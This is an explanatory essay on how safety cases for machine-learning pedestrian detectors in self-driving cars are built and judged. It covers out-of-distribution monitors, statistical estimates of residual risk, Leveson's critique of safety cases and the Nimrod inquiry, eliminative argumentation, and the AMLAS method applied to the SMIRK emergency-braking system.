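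A monitor that looks for outliers in a network's feature space can miss new kinds of input, because the network learns only the features it needs for its task. Dietterich and a colleague trained a network to recognise six classes of small photographs, then tested it on four classes it had never seen. Training had moved the images of the six known classes away from the centre of the feature space. Most of the new images stayed near the centre, and others landed among the known ones, so a monitor looking for distant outliers would have missed many of them. Networks trained on far more varied images do better, but Dietterich warns that no method is sure to detect everything new.

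Published error rates for such monitors depend on which unfamiliar images researchers chose for the test. They often set the alarm threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, then report the share of unfamiliar images that also pass. A monitor that rejects every photograph of a cat may still accept an image of a person lying on the road.

The false-alarm rate matters as much because most driving is normal. Suppose 1% of frames are outside the domain, and the monitor catches 90% of those but wrongly rejects 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 frames, it correctly rejects 90 and wrongly rejects 495, so about 85% of its alarms are false. Some of the false alarms will cluster in the same few seconds, but a driver would still soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

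SMIRK's safety cage raised false alarms of this kind when it rejected images of the construction worker. The written domain included road workers, and the detector could detect him even though the training data contained none. The cage checked whether an image resembled the training data, but the pedestrian's safety depended on whether the detector worked on that image.

A monitor can instead look for signs of trouble in the model's output. In Tempe, the label for one object changed from vehicle to unknown and back more than four seconds before the impact, when the car still had room to stop. A rule that slows the car when a label flickers is easy to propose in hindsight, but it would also react to harmless flickering, such as in the label for a distant signpost. Ryan and McDermid raise the same difficulty when they ask whether a system can tolerate a brief departure from its real domain.

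### Having somewhere safe to go

An alarm helps only if the car has a safe response and enough time to carry it out. Uber's main fallback was the operator, who was looking at the bottom of the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving. The software did not warn her when it began holding back the brakes, and it sounded an alert only a fifth of a second before impact.

The car's other possible fallback was an emergency braking system installed by Volvo, which built the car. Uber's system switched it off because the two systems' radars might interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its braking system on. The car avoided the woman in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse. The NTSB concluded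 that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection.

SMIRK's cage can only allow full braking or cancel it, so each mistake either leaves the driver to react to a pedestrian or risks ghost braking. Both mistakes would do less harm if the car slowed gently when the monitor's result was uncertain. Slowing from 70 to 40 km/h cuts the car's braking distance by about two thirds. A false alarm then adds a few seconds to the trip, and if a pedestrian really is there, the detector gets more images of them before the car has to brake.

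## Estimating what the lists leave out

Engineers can estimate how often a car will meet something its list leaves out. They count how often new kinds of failure turned up in testing, or measure how long the car drove without any failure.

### Known, unknown, harmless and hazardous

The automotive standard ISO 21448, often called SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), sorts driving scenarios into four groups by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

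| | Harmless | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | An upright pedestrian ahead in daylight | A person lying on the road, for SMIRK |
| Unknown | An odd costume that nobody considered but the detector can handle | A woman pushing a bicycle across the road, for Uber before the Tempe crash |

The hazardous example in the bottom row has to come from the past, because a scenario that somebody can describe is no longer unknown.

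A scenario becomes known when someone thinks of it, meets it on a test drive or finds it while investigating a crash. The developers then have to change something to make a hazardous scenario harmless. The options in ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) include modifying the system, restricting what it does and handing control to someone else. A harmless scenario can also become hazardous, since a retrained detector may miss people whom the old one found.

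*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives inputs unlike the training data as an example of the unknown hazardous group. Such inputs overlap with that group but don't all belong to it, since SMIRK's detector could find the unfamiliar construction worker.

*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that developers have to evaluate the known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. The recommended methods include exploring real roads and testing a fleet over a long period. A developer can therefore meet the standard with an incomplete list if the missing entries add an acceptably small risk.

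Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, work through the standard's example of ghost braking, in which a vehicle brakes without cause. Ghost braking must be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. If drivers cause one such collision per million kilometres (an invented figure), ghost braking may occur at most once per million kilometres.

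### Counting the failures seen once

Suppose a car meets 10,000 driving situations in testing, chosen at random from the driving it will later do. Reviewers sort its failures into kinds and find 15 kinds that occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next situation shows a new kind of failure is:

- kinds seen exactly once ÷ situations = 15 ÷ 10,000 = 0.15%

This works because a situation picked at random from the 10,000 shows a kind of failure absent from the other 9,999 only if it is one of the 15 whose kind of failure occurred only once. At this rate of 15 in 10,000, the engineers can expect to wait about 667 situations for the next new kind. Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, according to Böhme's *STADS* (2018), which applies it to software testing.

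Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose the same estimate for deciding when to release software. The estimate is an upper bound only on average. They simulated a program with 20 equally common defects and drew samples of 25 reports. The estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true figure in only 53% of samples. A safety case usually has one sample, so it needs a margin. If rare failures occur independently, a count of 15 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average of up to 23, so 0.23% is a safer figure than 0.15%.

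A bigger problem for a learned detector is deciding what counts as one kind of failure. Suppose it misses 40 pedestrians in the 10,000 situations. If the reviewers record them all as "missed pedestrian", no kind occurs exactly once and the estimate is zero. If they describe the misses in so much detail that each is unique, the estimate is 0.4%. In ordinary software, two crashes are the same kind if the same programming error caused them. A neural network has no such errors to trace, so the reviewers have to choose their categories before they look at the results. A safety case should give the estimate for both coarse and fine categories.

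The situations must also come from real use. Böhme applied the method to fuzzing, in which a program generates test inputs automatically. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that the result describes the inputs the program generates, which may have little in common with what users do.

### Why many rare failures keep the estimate high

Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary cars in *Software Risk and Autonomy*. Each meets a dangerous surprise once per million miles and completes a billion miles of testing, after which the developers fix everything they found.

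| | Car with 100 kinds of surprise | Car with 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds seen in testing | Almost certainly all | About 1% |
| Expected number of kinds seen exactly once | 0.05 | 990 |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | About 22 billion | 1.01 million |

(The kinds seen once and the 22 billion miles are not Koopman's figures, but they follow from his if surprises occur independently.)

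Testing makes the first car very safe but hardly improves the second, even though the second car's developers fixed about a thousand problems. They could easily mistake those fixes for progress if they didn't check the Good–Turing estimate. They saw 990 kinds of problem once each in a billion miles, so they should expect a new kind about every 1.01 million miles. After 100 billion miles, they would still find a new kind every 2.7 million miles, so a hundred times as much driving would make new kinds less than three times as rare.

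Koopman adds a question mark when he calls this pattern of very many rare events a "heavy tail distribution", so he does not claim to have measured it. But if real roads are like the second example, developers cannot make a car safe by driving it and fixing each failure as it occurs. His post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) suggests that they instead generalise from what they have seen to whole classes of unusual situations. If the car once fails to detect a person lying down, they should also consider people who sit, crouch or crawl.

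### Testing without a failure

If testers see no failures at all, they can still calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. A car that fails with probability *p* in each situation gets through *n* independent situations without failing with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives:

- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln 0.05 ÷ *n* ≈ 3/*n*

If the car's true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, it would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through *n* test situations without a failure. A thousand situations without a failure therefore support a failure rate below 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

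The same rule applies to distance. To show that a car has a fatal accident less than once per 100 million miles, testers need 300 million miles without one. A hundred cars running day and night at an average of 25 mph would take almost 14 years to drive that far.

A car ten times safer than required would still have a 26% chance of failing this test by having a fatal accident within the 300 million miles. Betschinske and colleagues explain that the developers may then have to modify the system and start again. They are not allowed to extend the test instead, because testers who can keep driving until the figures look good will approve too many unsafe cars.

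Developers can shorten the test by studying an event that is more common than a collision. If only one in ten cases of ghost braking would cause a collision, the limit on ghost braking can be ten times the limit on the collisions it causes. In the invented example above, the required distance then falls from three million kilometres to 300,000. But the developers also need good evidence for the one-in-ten figure. Betschinske and colleagues assess ten ways of reducing test driving and conclude that all have substantial gaps or shortcomings and none can fully replace test driving.

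Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider much stricter requirements, such as those for flight control. Suppose the probability that the software fails during a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. Software that just meets this limit would run for an average of ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once reduces the expected wait to 114 years, which is still far too long.

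They also show why two apparent shortcuts don't work:

- *Extrapolate from past repairs.* In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the flight requirement. Finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.
- *Use several independently written programs.* If each program fails once per 100,000 hours and they fail independently, any two fail together about once per ten billion hours. But if they really fail together once per ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program, joint failures were far more common than independence would predict.

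Butler and Finelli conclude that developers must either accept a less strict requirement or give up on demonstrating reliability by experiment. They allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the flight requirement would take 1.3 years. This exception may help in testing for missed pedestrians, since developers need to test only scenes that contain a pedestrian, but the scenes must be realistic. It helps less with ghost braking, which almost any object could trigger.

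### Adding earlier evidence

Bayesian methods combine test results with what engineers believed beforehand. In a simple version, the engineers express their earlier evidence as *n*₀ miles of failure-free driving, and the 95% limit becomes 3/(*n*₀ + *n*). Suppose an earlier model of the car drove 200 million miles without a fatal accident. If all of that evidence applies to the new model, another 100 million failure-free miles would meet the target. If only a quarter of it applies, the engineers need 250 million.

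This sensibly uses evidence that the 3/*n* rule ignores. But the amount of testing it saves depends on how much weight the engineers give the old model's record, and the new test is too short to check that judgement. In their summary of the ten approaches, Betschinske and colleagues give Bayesian methods a range of grades for threats to validity, from the best on their scale to the worst.

Engineers can also start from an estimate of how many kinds of failure exist. A kind that occurs *r* times per mile has a chance of about e^(−*rT*) of escaping notice in *T* miles of testing. The risk it leaves behind is therefore *r*·e^(−*rT*) on average. This is greatest when *r* = 1/*T*, because more common failures are likely to be found and rarer ones do little harm. If there are *N* kinds and the developers fix all those they find without causing new ones, then:

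- expected remaining failures per mile ≤ *N* ÷ (2.718 × *T*)

For 100 kinds and a billion miles, this guarantees no more than one failure per 27 million miles on average. For 100,000 kinds, the guarantee weakens to one per 27,000 miles, which is useless. The method works well if someone can defend a small value of *N*, as an engineer might for a simple control program, but nobody knows how to count in advance the ways a neural network can fail.

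### How often the monitor misses an exit

With a list of safe conditions, we similarly need to estimate how often the car meets a situation outside the list and the monitor misses it. If 1% of situations are outside the list and the monitor misses 10% of those, this happens in 0.1% of situations.

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, states a condition-based claim formally: for every input that satisfies the assumptions, the output must satisfy the guarantees. Nobody can prove this for all inputs, so Burton replaces it with a minimum probability:

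- P(guarantees hold | assumptions hold) ≥ acceptance criterion

Inputs that violate the assumptions do not affect this probability, so a developer can meet the criterion with a car that often leaves its domain and behaves badly there. Burton therefore requires a separate argument that the assumptions hold during operation.

Undetected exits can account for most of the risk. Suppose the car fails in 0.01% of situations inside its domain and in 20% of the undetected ones outside it. With the figures above, undetected exits make up 0.1% of all situations, so the car fails outside its domain in 0.02% of situations (0.1% × 20%) and inside it in about 0.01%. Two thirds of the failures then occur outside the domain, and further testing inside it would not reduce them.

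Undetected exits are hard to count because the monitor raises no alarm, so people have to review a random sample of recordings, including the uneventful ones. If they check 3,000 situations and find no undetected exit, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the rate of such exits. Reviewing only the recordings that triggered an alarm would take less time, but it would reveal false alarms and not undetected exits.

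Reviewers can also recognise an exit only if the list describes it. SMIRK's published conditions, for example, do not exclude a person lying in the road, so a recording of one counts against the safety case only if the car fails to brake and someone notices. A developer therefore has to estimate the rate of undetected exits and the rate of failures inside the domain. The Good–Turing estimate can help with both, because reviewers can count failures and also unfamiliar conditions that they saw only once.

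### When the future differs from the sample

All of these estimates assume that future situations resemble the tested ones. Burton argues that nobody can fully describe the distribution of situations a self-driving car will meet, so a measured failure rate is only an approximation. For instance, test routes may include too few schools or too little winter driving. More miles on the same routes would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error from those gaps.

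Retraining changes the detector, so developers need a new estimate based on situations that played no part in the retraining. Suppose they add the 15 failures that occurred once to the training data, then rerun the new detector on the same 10,000 situations. If it handles them all, the Good–Turing estimate falls to zero, but this proves little because the developers fitted the detector to those failures. The true chance of a new kind of failure may still be 0.15%, or higher.

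Repairs can also expose hidden failures. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas compare a defect to a closed door, since users cannot encounter any defects behind it until someone fixes it. They argue that the hidden defects cannot affect more users than the first defect does. But if testers have seen the first defect many times, it adds nothing to the count of defects seen once, and fixing it could expose many users to the defects behind it. Suppose SMIRK's radar missed everyone on bends. Its detector would not receive images of those people until the radar was repaired, and would then have to handle them for the first time. The paper therefore claims only that each estimate is valid for the software as it was when the reports came in.

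A car's failure rate can rise because its environment changes, even if the car does not. For example, a detector might fail in one of 100,000 ordinary situations but in one of 100 that involve an electric scooter. If scooters appear in one of 10,000 situations, the overall failure rate is about 1.1 in 100,000. If they become popular and appear in one of 100, it rises tenfold, to about 11 in 100,000. According to Koopman, haze and a slightly out-of-focus camera can also cause significant trouble.

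In the 2022 edition of the standard, ISO added a clause on monitoring cars after their release. Developers can use this monitoring to check their earlier estimate of the remaining risk. It would reveal the scooter problem eventually, but only after cars on public roads had started to fail more often.

An adversary can deliberately create a situation that would rarely occur by chance. Suppose a pattern on a jacket makes the detector miss its wearer, and the pattern would appear by chance in one in a trillion situations. It adds almost nothing to the estimated failure rate, and no feasible amount of ordinary driving would reveal it. But anyone who discovers the pattern can print it on a jacket and make the detector fail every time. Koopman shows a photograph of a bus that a neural network no longer recognises after a change so slight that he has to magnify the change.

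ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, and ISO's 2021 draft of the standard refers attacks on a vehicle's security to another standard, ISO/SAE 21434. This division makes sense statistically, because the likelihood of an attack depends on who wants to carry it out and how hard it is, not on how often the input occurs by chance. A red team can provide some evidence of how hard an attack is. If the team searches for a month and finds nothing, the detector can probably withstand a month of similar effort. But this result can't be turned into a failure rate for the road, because the next attacker may know more about the detector or try something the team never considered.

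## Whether the argument should try to prove safety or refute danger

A red team tries to show that a system is dangerous, while the people who write its safety case usually try to show that it is safe. Some engineers think the writers should work more like the red team. The writers would start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute every reason for believing it.

This choice is separate from the choice of list, because a team can list hazards and still set out to confirm that a system is safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) gives an example in which the top claim is that an insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use. The supporting claims are that the developers have dealt with the hazards of low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. A team can also list safe conditions and then try to disprove the list, for instance by searching for a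 scene in clear daylight in which SMIRK fails to brake.

### Leveson's objection

The best-known criticism of safety cases comes from Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. Her argument about bias runs roughly as follows:

1. A safety case is an argument for why a system is safe.
2. People who set out to support a conclusion look for evidence in its favour and tend to ignore evidence against it. Psychologists call this confirmation bias.
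3. The writers of a safety case are therefore likely to overlook ways in which the system could do harm.
4. A regulator who reads their argument tends to adopt their outlook instead of opposing it.
5. Engineers should therefore look for the ways in which the system is unsafe.

The first premise is Leveson's narrow definition of the term. Andrew Rae attributed the fourth premise to her in a mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014). Peter Ladkin replied by asking why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs do not suffer badly from the same bias. The question is fair, but civil aviation also has detailed technical rules, so its record is weak evidence about the effect of the argument alone.

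The premises also don't justify so strong a conclusion. If the writers are biased, someone else could look for the dangers, or the writers could keep their claim and invite challenges to it.

### What went wrong with the Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) attributes the fire to fuel leaking onto hot pipes. It broke out in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic extinguishers.

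Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. The Nimrod's safety case had taken nearly four years to produce and cost over £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Haddon-Cave found that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers".

Haddon-Cave blamed the failure of the Nimrod safety case on a widespread belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) quotes his finding that the people involved thought they were "merely documenting something which they already knew". *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* (Human Factors 101) recounts that he also described the work as "archaeological" because the team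 gathered old design documents instead of analysing the aircraft afresh.

Thirty years of flying was evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than it seemed. In a later speech, published by the Judiciary of England and Wales as *Piper 25*, Haddon-Cave noted that fuel had leaked in the 1970s and 1980s without alarming anyone. The aircraft were also getting older and flying more, so the fleet's past record was a poor guide to its future safety.

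This is good evidence for the second and third premises of Leveson's argument, although outsourcing, budget cuts and reorganisation also played a part. It is weaker evidence against safety cases in general. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* says the review cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. But Haddon-Cave also concluded, in a passage Hawkins quotes, that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have saved the aircraft. He complained that people had assumed safety when they should have been managing risk, and he wanted to replace safety cases with "Risk Cases". According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, these had to be succinct, home-grown and easy to understand, among other things.

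### The replies to Leveson

In a review also titled *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Peter Wilkinson disputes Leveson's statement that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. He finds no source for it and says that North Sea data do not support it. However, the data he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the UK's offshore safety case rules took effect, so they cannot show whether the rules reduced accidents. Wilkinson worked on those rules as a regulator, so he knows them well but also has a stake in them.

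Wilkinson accepts that confirmation bias is an important problem, but he responds that regulators in the UK and Australia rigorously challenge each safety case. He considers the Nimrod safety case a seriously flawed model. His defense works only if regulators do not adopt the outlook of the people who wrote the safety case, and Leveson's fourth premise is that they tend to do so. Wilkinson also points out that fixed rules have a similar weakness, since they imply that engineers will be safe if they comply.

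Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, reject some criticisms of safety cases as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write them at the end of development, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further and states that researchers have shown that producing an unbiased safety case is extremely difficult or even impossible.

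Neither side has much evidence about results. Habli and colleagues found little serious research on whether safety cases improve safety enough to justify their cost. The main review relied on published literature and interviews, and reports of successful projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes". The effect is hard to measure because major accidents are rare and no company will build the same system twice to compare two ways of assuring it. Habli and colleagues therefore want researchers to study when and how safety cases work better than the alternatives. They doubt that safety cases have no effect, because a safety case at least takes money that could pay for other safety work.

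### Building the doubts into the argument

*Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) makes the search for danger part of the argument. It draws on Francis Bacon's 1620 proposal that scientists should establish a theory by ruling out the reasons why it might be false. In the resulting method, eliminative argumentation, writers list reasons why a claim or its support could be wrong, called defeaters, and try to remove them. Confidence in the claim grows as they remove defeaters, and a successful test adds confidence only when someone can name the doubt it removes.

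A defeater either contradicts the claim (rebutting), challenges the evidence (undermining), or gives a reason why the conclusion might not follow even from good evidence (undercutting). A short eliminative argument for SMIRK could start from the claim that SMIRK prevents the car from hitting pedestrians in its listed conditions. The version check is invented, but the other results come from SMIRK's developers.

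| Doubt | Kind | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIRK misses too many people | Rebutting | It missed 3.2% within 50 metres on the final test set, and the limit is 7% | Depends on the next two doubts |
| The team tested an old version | Undermining | The tested files match the current ones | Removed |
| The test images show too few kinds of people | Undercutting | They include only one adult man | Open |
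| SMIRK detects someone but the car still hits them | Rebutting | This happened in one of 25 system tests | Confirmed |
| There is a danger that nobody has listed | Undercutting | None yet | Open |

Since the doubt is confirmed, the claim is false as it stands. The developers could improve the brake or narrow the claim to situations in which the car has enough room to stop. They could also openly accept the collision as a remaining risk, if they can show that the risk is small enough.

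### Why the number of removed doubts is not a probability

Goodenough and colleagues count only the most specific doubts, so they would leave out the first row and score the developers 1|4, for one doubt removed out of four. They call this score a Baconian probability, but stress that it is neither a fraction nor the chance that the claim is true. In their own example, about whether the markings on a medical device's keypad are clear, the score is 4|6. The two remaining doubts are that the test users and the conditions of use may not have been typical. They consider these doubts more informative than the score.

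Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, objects that the score treats all doubts as equally important. Suppose engineers cite a test report as evidence. They may have tested the wrong version of the software, or a random memory error may have corrupted the report while someone was typing it. The second possibility is extremely unlikely, but ruling it out raises the score just as much as ruling out the first.

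Graydon traces the notation to the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who used it to rank hypotheses by a series of tests, each of which includes everything in the tests before it. For a pedestrian detector, the first test might vary posture, the second posture and light, and the third posture, light and clothing. A detector that passes the second test has also passed the first, so it has more support than one that passes only the first, though nobody can say how much more. Removed doubts have no such order, so a higher count of them need not mean stronger support.

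The score also depends on how finely the writers divide their doubts. If SMIRK's developers split "the team tested an old version" into separate doubts about the detector, the safety cage, the radar software and the braking software, and removed all four, the score would rise from 1|4 to 4|7 without the car being any safer. Graydon describes a proposal by Duan and colleagues to use the numbers of removed and remaining doubts as the two parameters of a beta distribution, a standard way of representing uncertainty about a probability. The distribution's average would rise from 25% to 57% after the split.

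Counting only the remaining doubts avoids this mistake, since three remain in both versions. But that count also depends on how the doubts are worded. The developers could split "too few kinds of people" into posture, clothing and age, which would leave five doubts instead of three. Graydon accepts that a count might still be useful, but he knows of no study showing that its benefits outweigh the errors it can cause, and he wants it to have another name.

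Diemert and colleagues instead describe confidence in words and explain each judgement. For a sorting routine, they suggest that code inspection and tests give moderate confidence that it has no defects, and that adding a formal proof raises this to high. Words are less precise than a score, but a reviewer can see the reason for each step and disagree with it.

### The logic in both directions

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, explain how arguing for safety relates to arguing against danger. Assurance 2.0, a method for writing safety cases, favours positive arguments and lets anyone attach a defeater to any part of a case. Writers can also prove a claim by attaching its exact opposite and refuting that, because in classical logic "the car is not unsafe" is equivalent to "the car is safe".

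However, failing to show that a system is dangerous does not show that it is safe. Bloomfield and colleagues classify every claim as true, false or unsupported. If a red team tries and fails to prove that a brake is unsafe, the claim "the brake is unsafe" may only be unsupported, in which case "the brake is safe" is unsupported too. To establish that the brake is safe, the developers have to show that "the brake is unsafe" is false.

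The steps of the argument also change form. Write D for "the detector reports the pedestrian", C for "the safety cage accepts the image", B for "the brakes work" and S for "the car stops in time". The positive argument and its apparent opposite are:

- If D *and* C *and* B, then S.
- If not D *or* not C *or* not B, then not S.

Someone arguing for safety has to establish all three conditions, while someone arguing for danger has to show only that one fails, because negating the safety claim changes "and" to "or". The same change occurs when engineers complement a fault tree.

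But the second line does not follow from the first. The first means that the three conditions are sufficient for the car to stop in time, while the second means that each is necessary. D is not necessary, because the driver may still stop the car if SMIRK's detector misses someone. Inferring the second line from the first is the fallacy of denying the antecedent. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that the inference is valid only if the listed conditions are necessary as well as sufficient.

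Developers who want to refute danger do not need the second line, though. They need to know that a car that fails to stop in time must have one of the listed failures:

- If not S, then not D *or* not C *or* not B.

This is logically equivalent to the first line. It can be false only if the detector reports the pedestrian, the cage accepts the image and the brakes work, but the car still hits the person. That happened in the SMIRK test with someone running towards the car. A list of safe conditions that omits "the car has enough distance to stop" is wrong for the same reason as a list of failures that omits "the car has too little distance to stop".

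Both directions therefore need a completeness claim. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an electrician who argues that a new light works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring all work. The electrician also has to claim that nothing else matters. A sceptic objects that the bulb could work now and burn out soon. Adding a fourth component to the list would not answer this objection, because the list needs to account for time.

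The completeness claim in an eliminative argument is that the writers have found every doubt that matters. Diemert and colleagues acknowledge that listing doubts only replaces one question about completeness with another. They suggest supporting the claim with an argument, for example that experienced people searched systematically for doubts. They also suggest telling decision-makers about the doubt that remains.

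Redundancy can make a positive argument look easier than it is. If developers argue that a car is safe because the detector *or* the driver will notice a pedestrian, they could satisfy the "or" by analysing only the detector, even though nobody knows in advance which of the two will notice. Bloomfield and colleagues would require them to show that the car is safe when only the detector notices, when only the driver does, and when both do. The last case matters because the two may interfere, for example if a driver's tap on the pedal resets the automatic brake.

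### What the reviewer looks for

Since the logic is the same, the reason to try to refute danger has to be its effect on what people look for. A reviewer who reads "the detector finds pedestrians in clear daylight" will probably check the supporting test results. One who reads "the detector misses someone in clear daylight" has to think about who that might be, and may think of a person lying on the road. Similarly, a team trying to show that the Nimrod was unsafe would have had more reason to ask where leaking fuel could reach something hot.

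Writers can still list only the doubts they know how to answer. Graydon says that Goodenough and colleagues assume developers will not deliberately choose their doubts to mislead. But people who sincerely believe an aircraft is safe can produce a reassuring list without intending to mislead, so it matters who raises the doubts. Hawkins keeps the positive claim but has the writers stop after each level of the argument to look for challenges and deal with them. Independent reviewers then examine the result.

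Engineers disagree about whether those reviewers should see doubts the developers have already answered. Bloomfield et al. quote a colleague, Shankar, who holds that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". But a reviewer who has an objection may want to know whether the developers considered it and how they resolved it. The software for Assurance 2.0 can show or hide the answered doubts.

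Hiding the developers' doubts at first also lets the reviewer write an independent list and compare the two. Suppose the developers list 20 doubts and the reviewer lists 15, with 10 on both lists. The reviewer has found half of the developers' doubts. If the reviewer is equally likely to find any other doubt, the 15 are about half of all the doubts, so there are about 30 in total. The two lists together contain 25, so about five are missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because both sides tend to think of the obvious doubts, and the estimate cannot account for doubts that neither side could have imagined.

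## What each list finds and how one safety case uses both

A team has to find the hazards before it can argue for safety from either list, and most kinds of hazard are easier to find from one list than from the other.

| Hazard | List and step most likely to find it | What that step can miss | Braking example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken component | Failures: go through the parts one at a time | Breakages that do harm only in combination | The camera freezes on a picture of an empty road |
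| Functional insufficiency | Both: name the error, then test for it across the listed conditions | A condition that nobody varied | The detector misses people who are partly hidden |
| Harmful interaction of working parts | Failures: ask when each command would be dangerous | An interaction that the analyst dismisses | The driver taps the pedal and cancels the automatic braking |
| Situation outside the domain | Conditions: compare each limit with what the road can bring | A change that no sensor detects | Fog comes down on a clear road |
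| Shared cause | Failures: look for one event that defeats several safeguards | A cause that also affects the tests | Low sun dazzles both the camera and the driver |
| Wrong requirement | Conditions: ask what it takes to achieve the goal | A goal that nobody stated | The car brakes on time but has too little room to stop |
| Deliberate attack | Failures: have a red team try to defeat the system | An attacker with more time or knowledge | A printed jacket hides its wearer from the detector |

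Engineers most clearly need both lists when dealing with functional insufficiencies. "Misses a pedestrian" is an obvious entry on a failure list, but it is too general to act on until tests across the listed operating conditions show when it happens.

Engineers also turn failure modes into limits on the operating conditions. If a fault tree shows that low sun can dazzle the camera and the driver together, the simplest response is to restrict the system to times when the sun is high. SMIRK's domain already requires an overhead sun. Such a restriction makes the safety claim easier to support, but it doesn't protect pedestrians in the evening, when the automatic brake is off.

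A condition list gives little protection against attackers, who can stay within it. Someone wearing a jacket printed to fool the system on a clear rural road breaks none of SMIRK's conditions. Such attacks are much easier to find than to defend against. According to the National Academies, researchers have not raised accuracy under attack much above 70% on RobustBench, a standard test for image-recognition models.

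### AMLAS

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, introduced a method from the University of York for writing the safety case of a learned component. Paterson and colleagues describe a later version. It has six stages, each with a template argument whose blanks the developers fill in:

1. *Scoping.* The argument claims that the component meets its safety requirements in a defined environment. Both lists enter here. A description of the environment supplies the conditions, and the safety requirements come from a hazard analysis of the whole system.
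2. *Requirements.* Developers translate the safety requirements into terms they can test a model against, and argue that the translation keeps their intent. Performance requirements limit the model's errors. Robustness requirements list the conditions, such as rain or glare, in which those limits must hold.
3. *Data.* The argument claims that the data are good enough to develop and test the model. Among other things, they have to include the conditions listed in the previous stage.
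4. *Learning.* The argument claims that the developers chose and trained the model appropriately. They record their reasons, including how they traded missed objects against false alarms.
5. *Verification.* The argument claims that the model meets each requirement on data that played no part in its development. These data should contain more than the usual share of difficult but realistic cases, so this stage is partly a search for failures.
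6. *Deployment.* The argument claims that the component still meets its requirements inside the complete system. Developers write down what they assumed about its surroundings and monitor whether those assumptions hold.

The top claim in AMLAS is condition-based because it applies only in the defined environment, but the requirements come from hazards. AMLAS therefore needs both lists to be complete, but it doesn't provide a method for completing either. The template assumes that the system's safety process has identified the right requirements. Paterson and colleagues call a complete description of an open environment "particularly challenging", although they need one to design the monitors.

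They suggest that developers may want to add separate arguments for why the environment description and similar documents are good enough, but they leave these arguments out of the template diagrams for clarity. A reviewer who works only from the diagram will see the hazard assumption in a side note, but no argument that the list of conditions is complete.

### SMIRK's safety case

Borg and colleagues took SMIRK through all six stages. Their 2022 results come from a small detector in a simple simulated world, so they are useful as a worked example but not as a guide to how well current detectors perform.

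The case starts from one requirement, that SMIRK brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The developers derived the requirement to identify pedestrians from "if" and the requirement to reject other objects from "only if". Reviewers from the partner organisations then inspected the requirements and found two missing: detection must not depend on a pedestrian's size or appearance. The reviewers had worked separately before they met, so the team could compare their findings to estimate how many problems remained.

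The main claims rest on different lists:

| Claim | Rests on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The hazards are missed pedestrians and ghost braking | Failures | A workshop |
| The data cover the domain's pedestrians, speeds, angles and distances | Conditions | The scripts that generated the images, and automatic checks |
| Misses and false alarms stay within their limits | Failures | The final test set |
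| SMIRK brakes for pedestrians throughout the domain | Conditions | 25 simulated scenarios |
| SMIRK does not brake for other objects | Failures | 13 simulated scenarios with simple shapes |
| SMIRK responds safely to unfamiliar images | Conditions | The safety cage and the driver |

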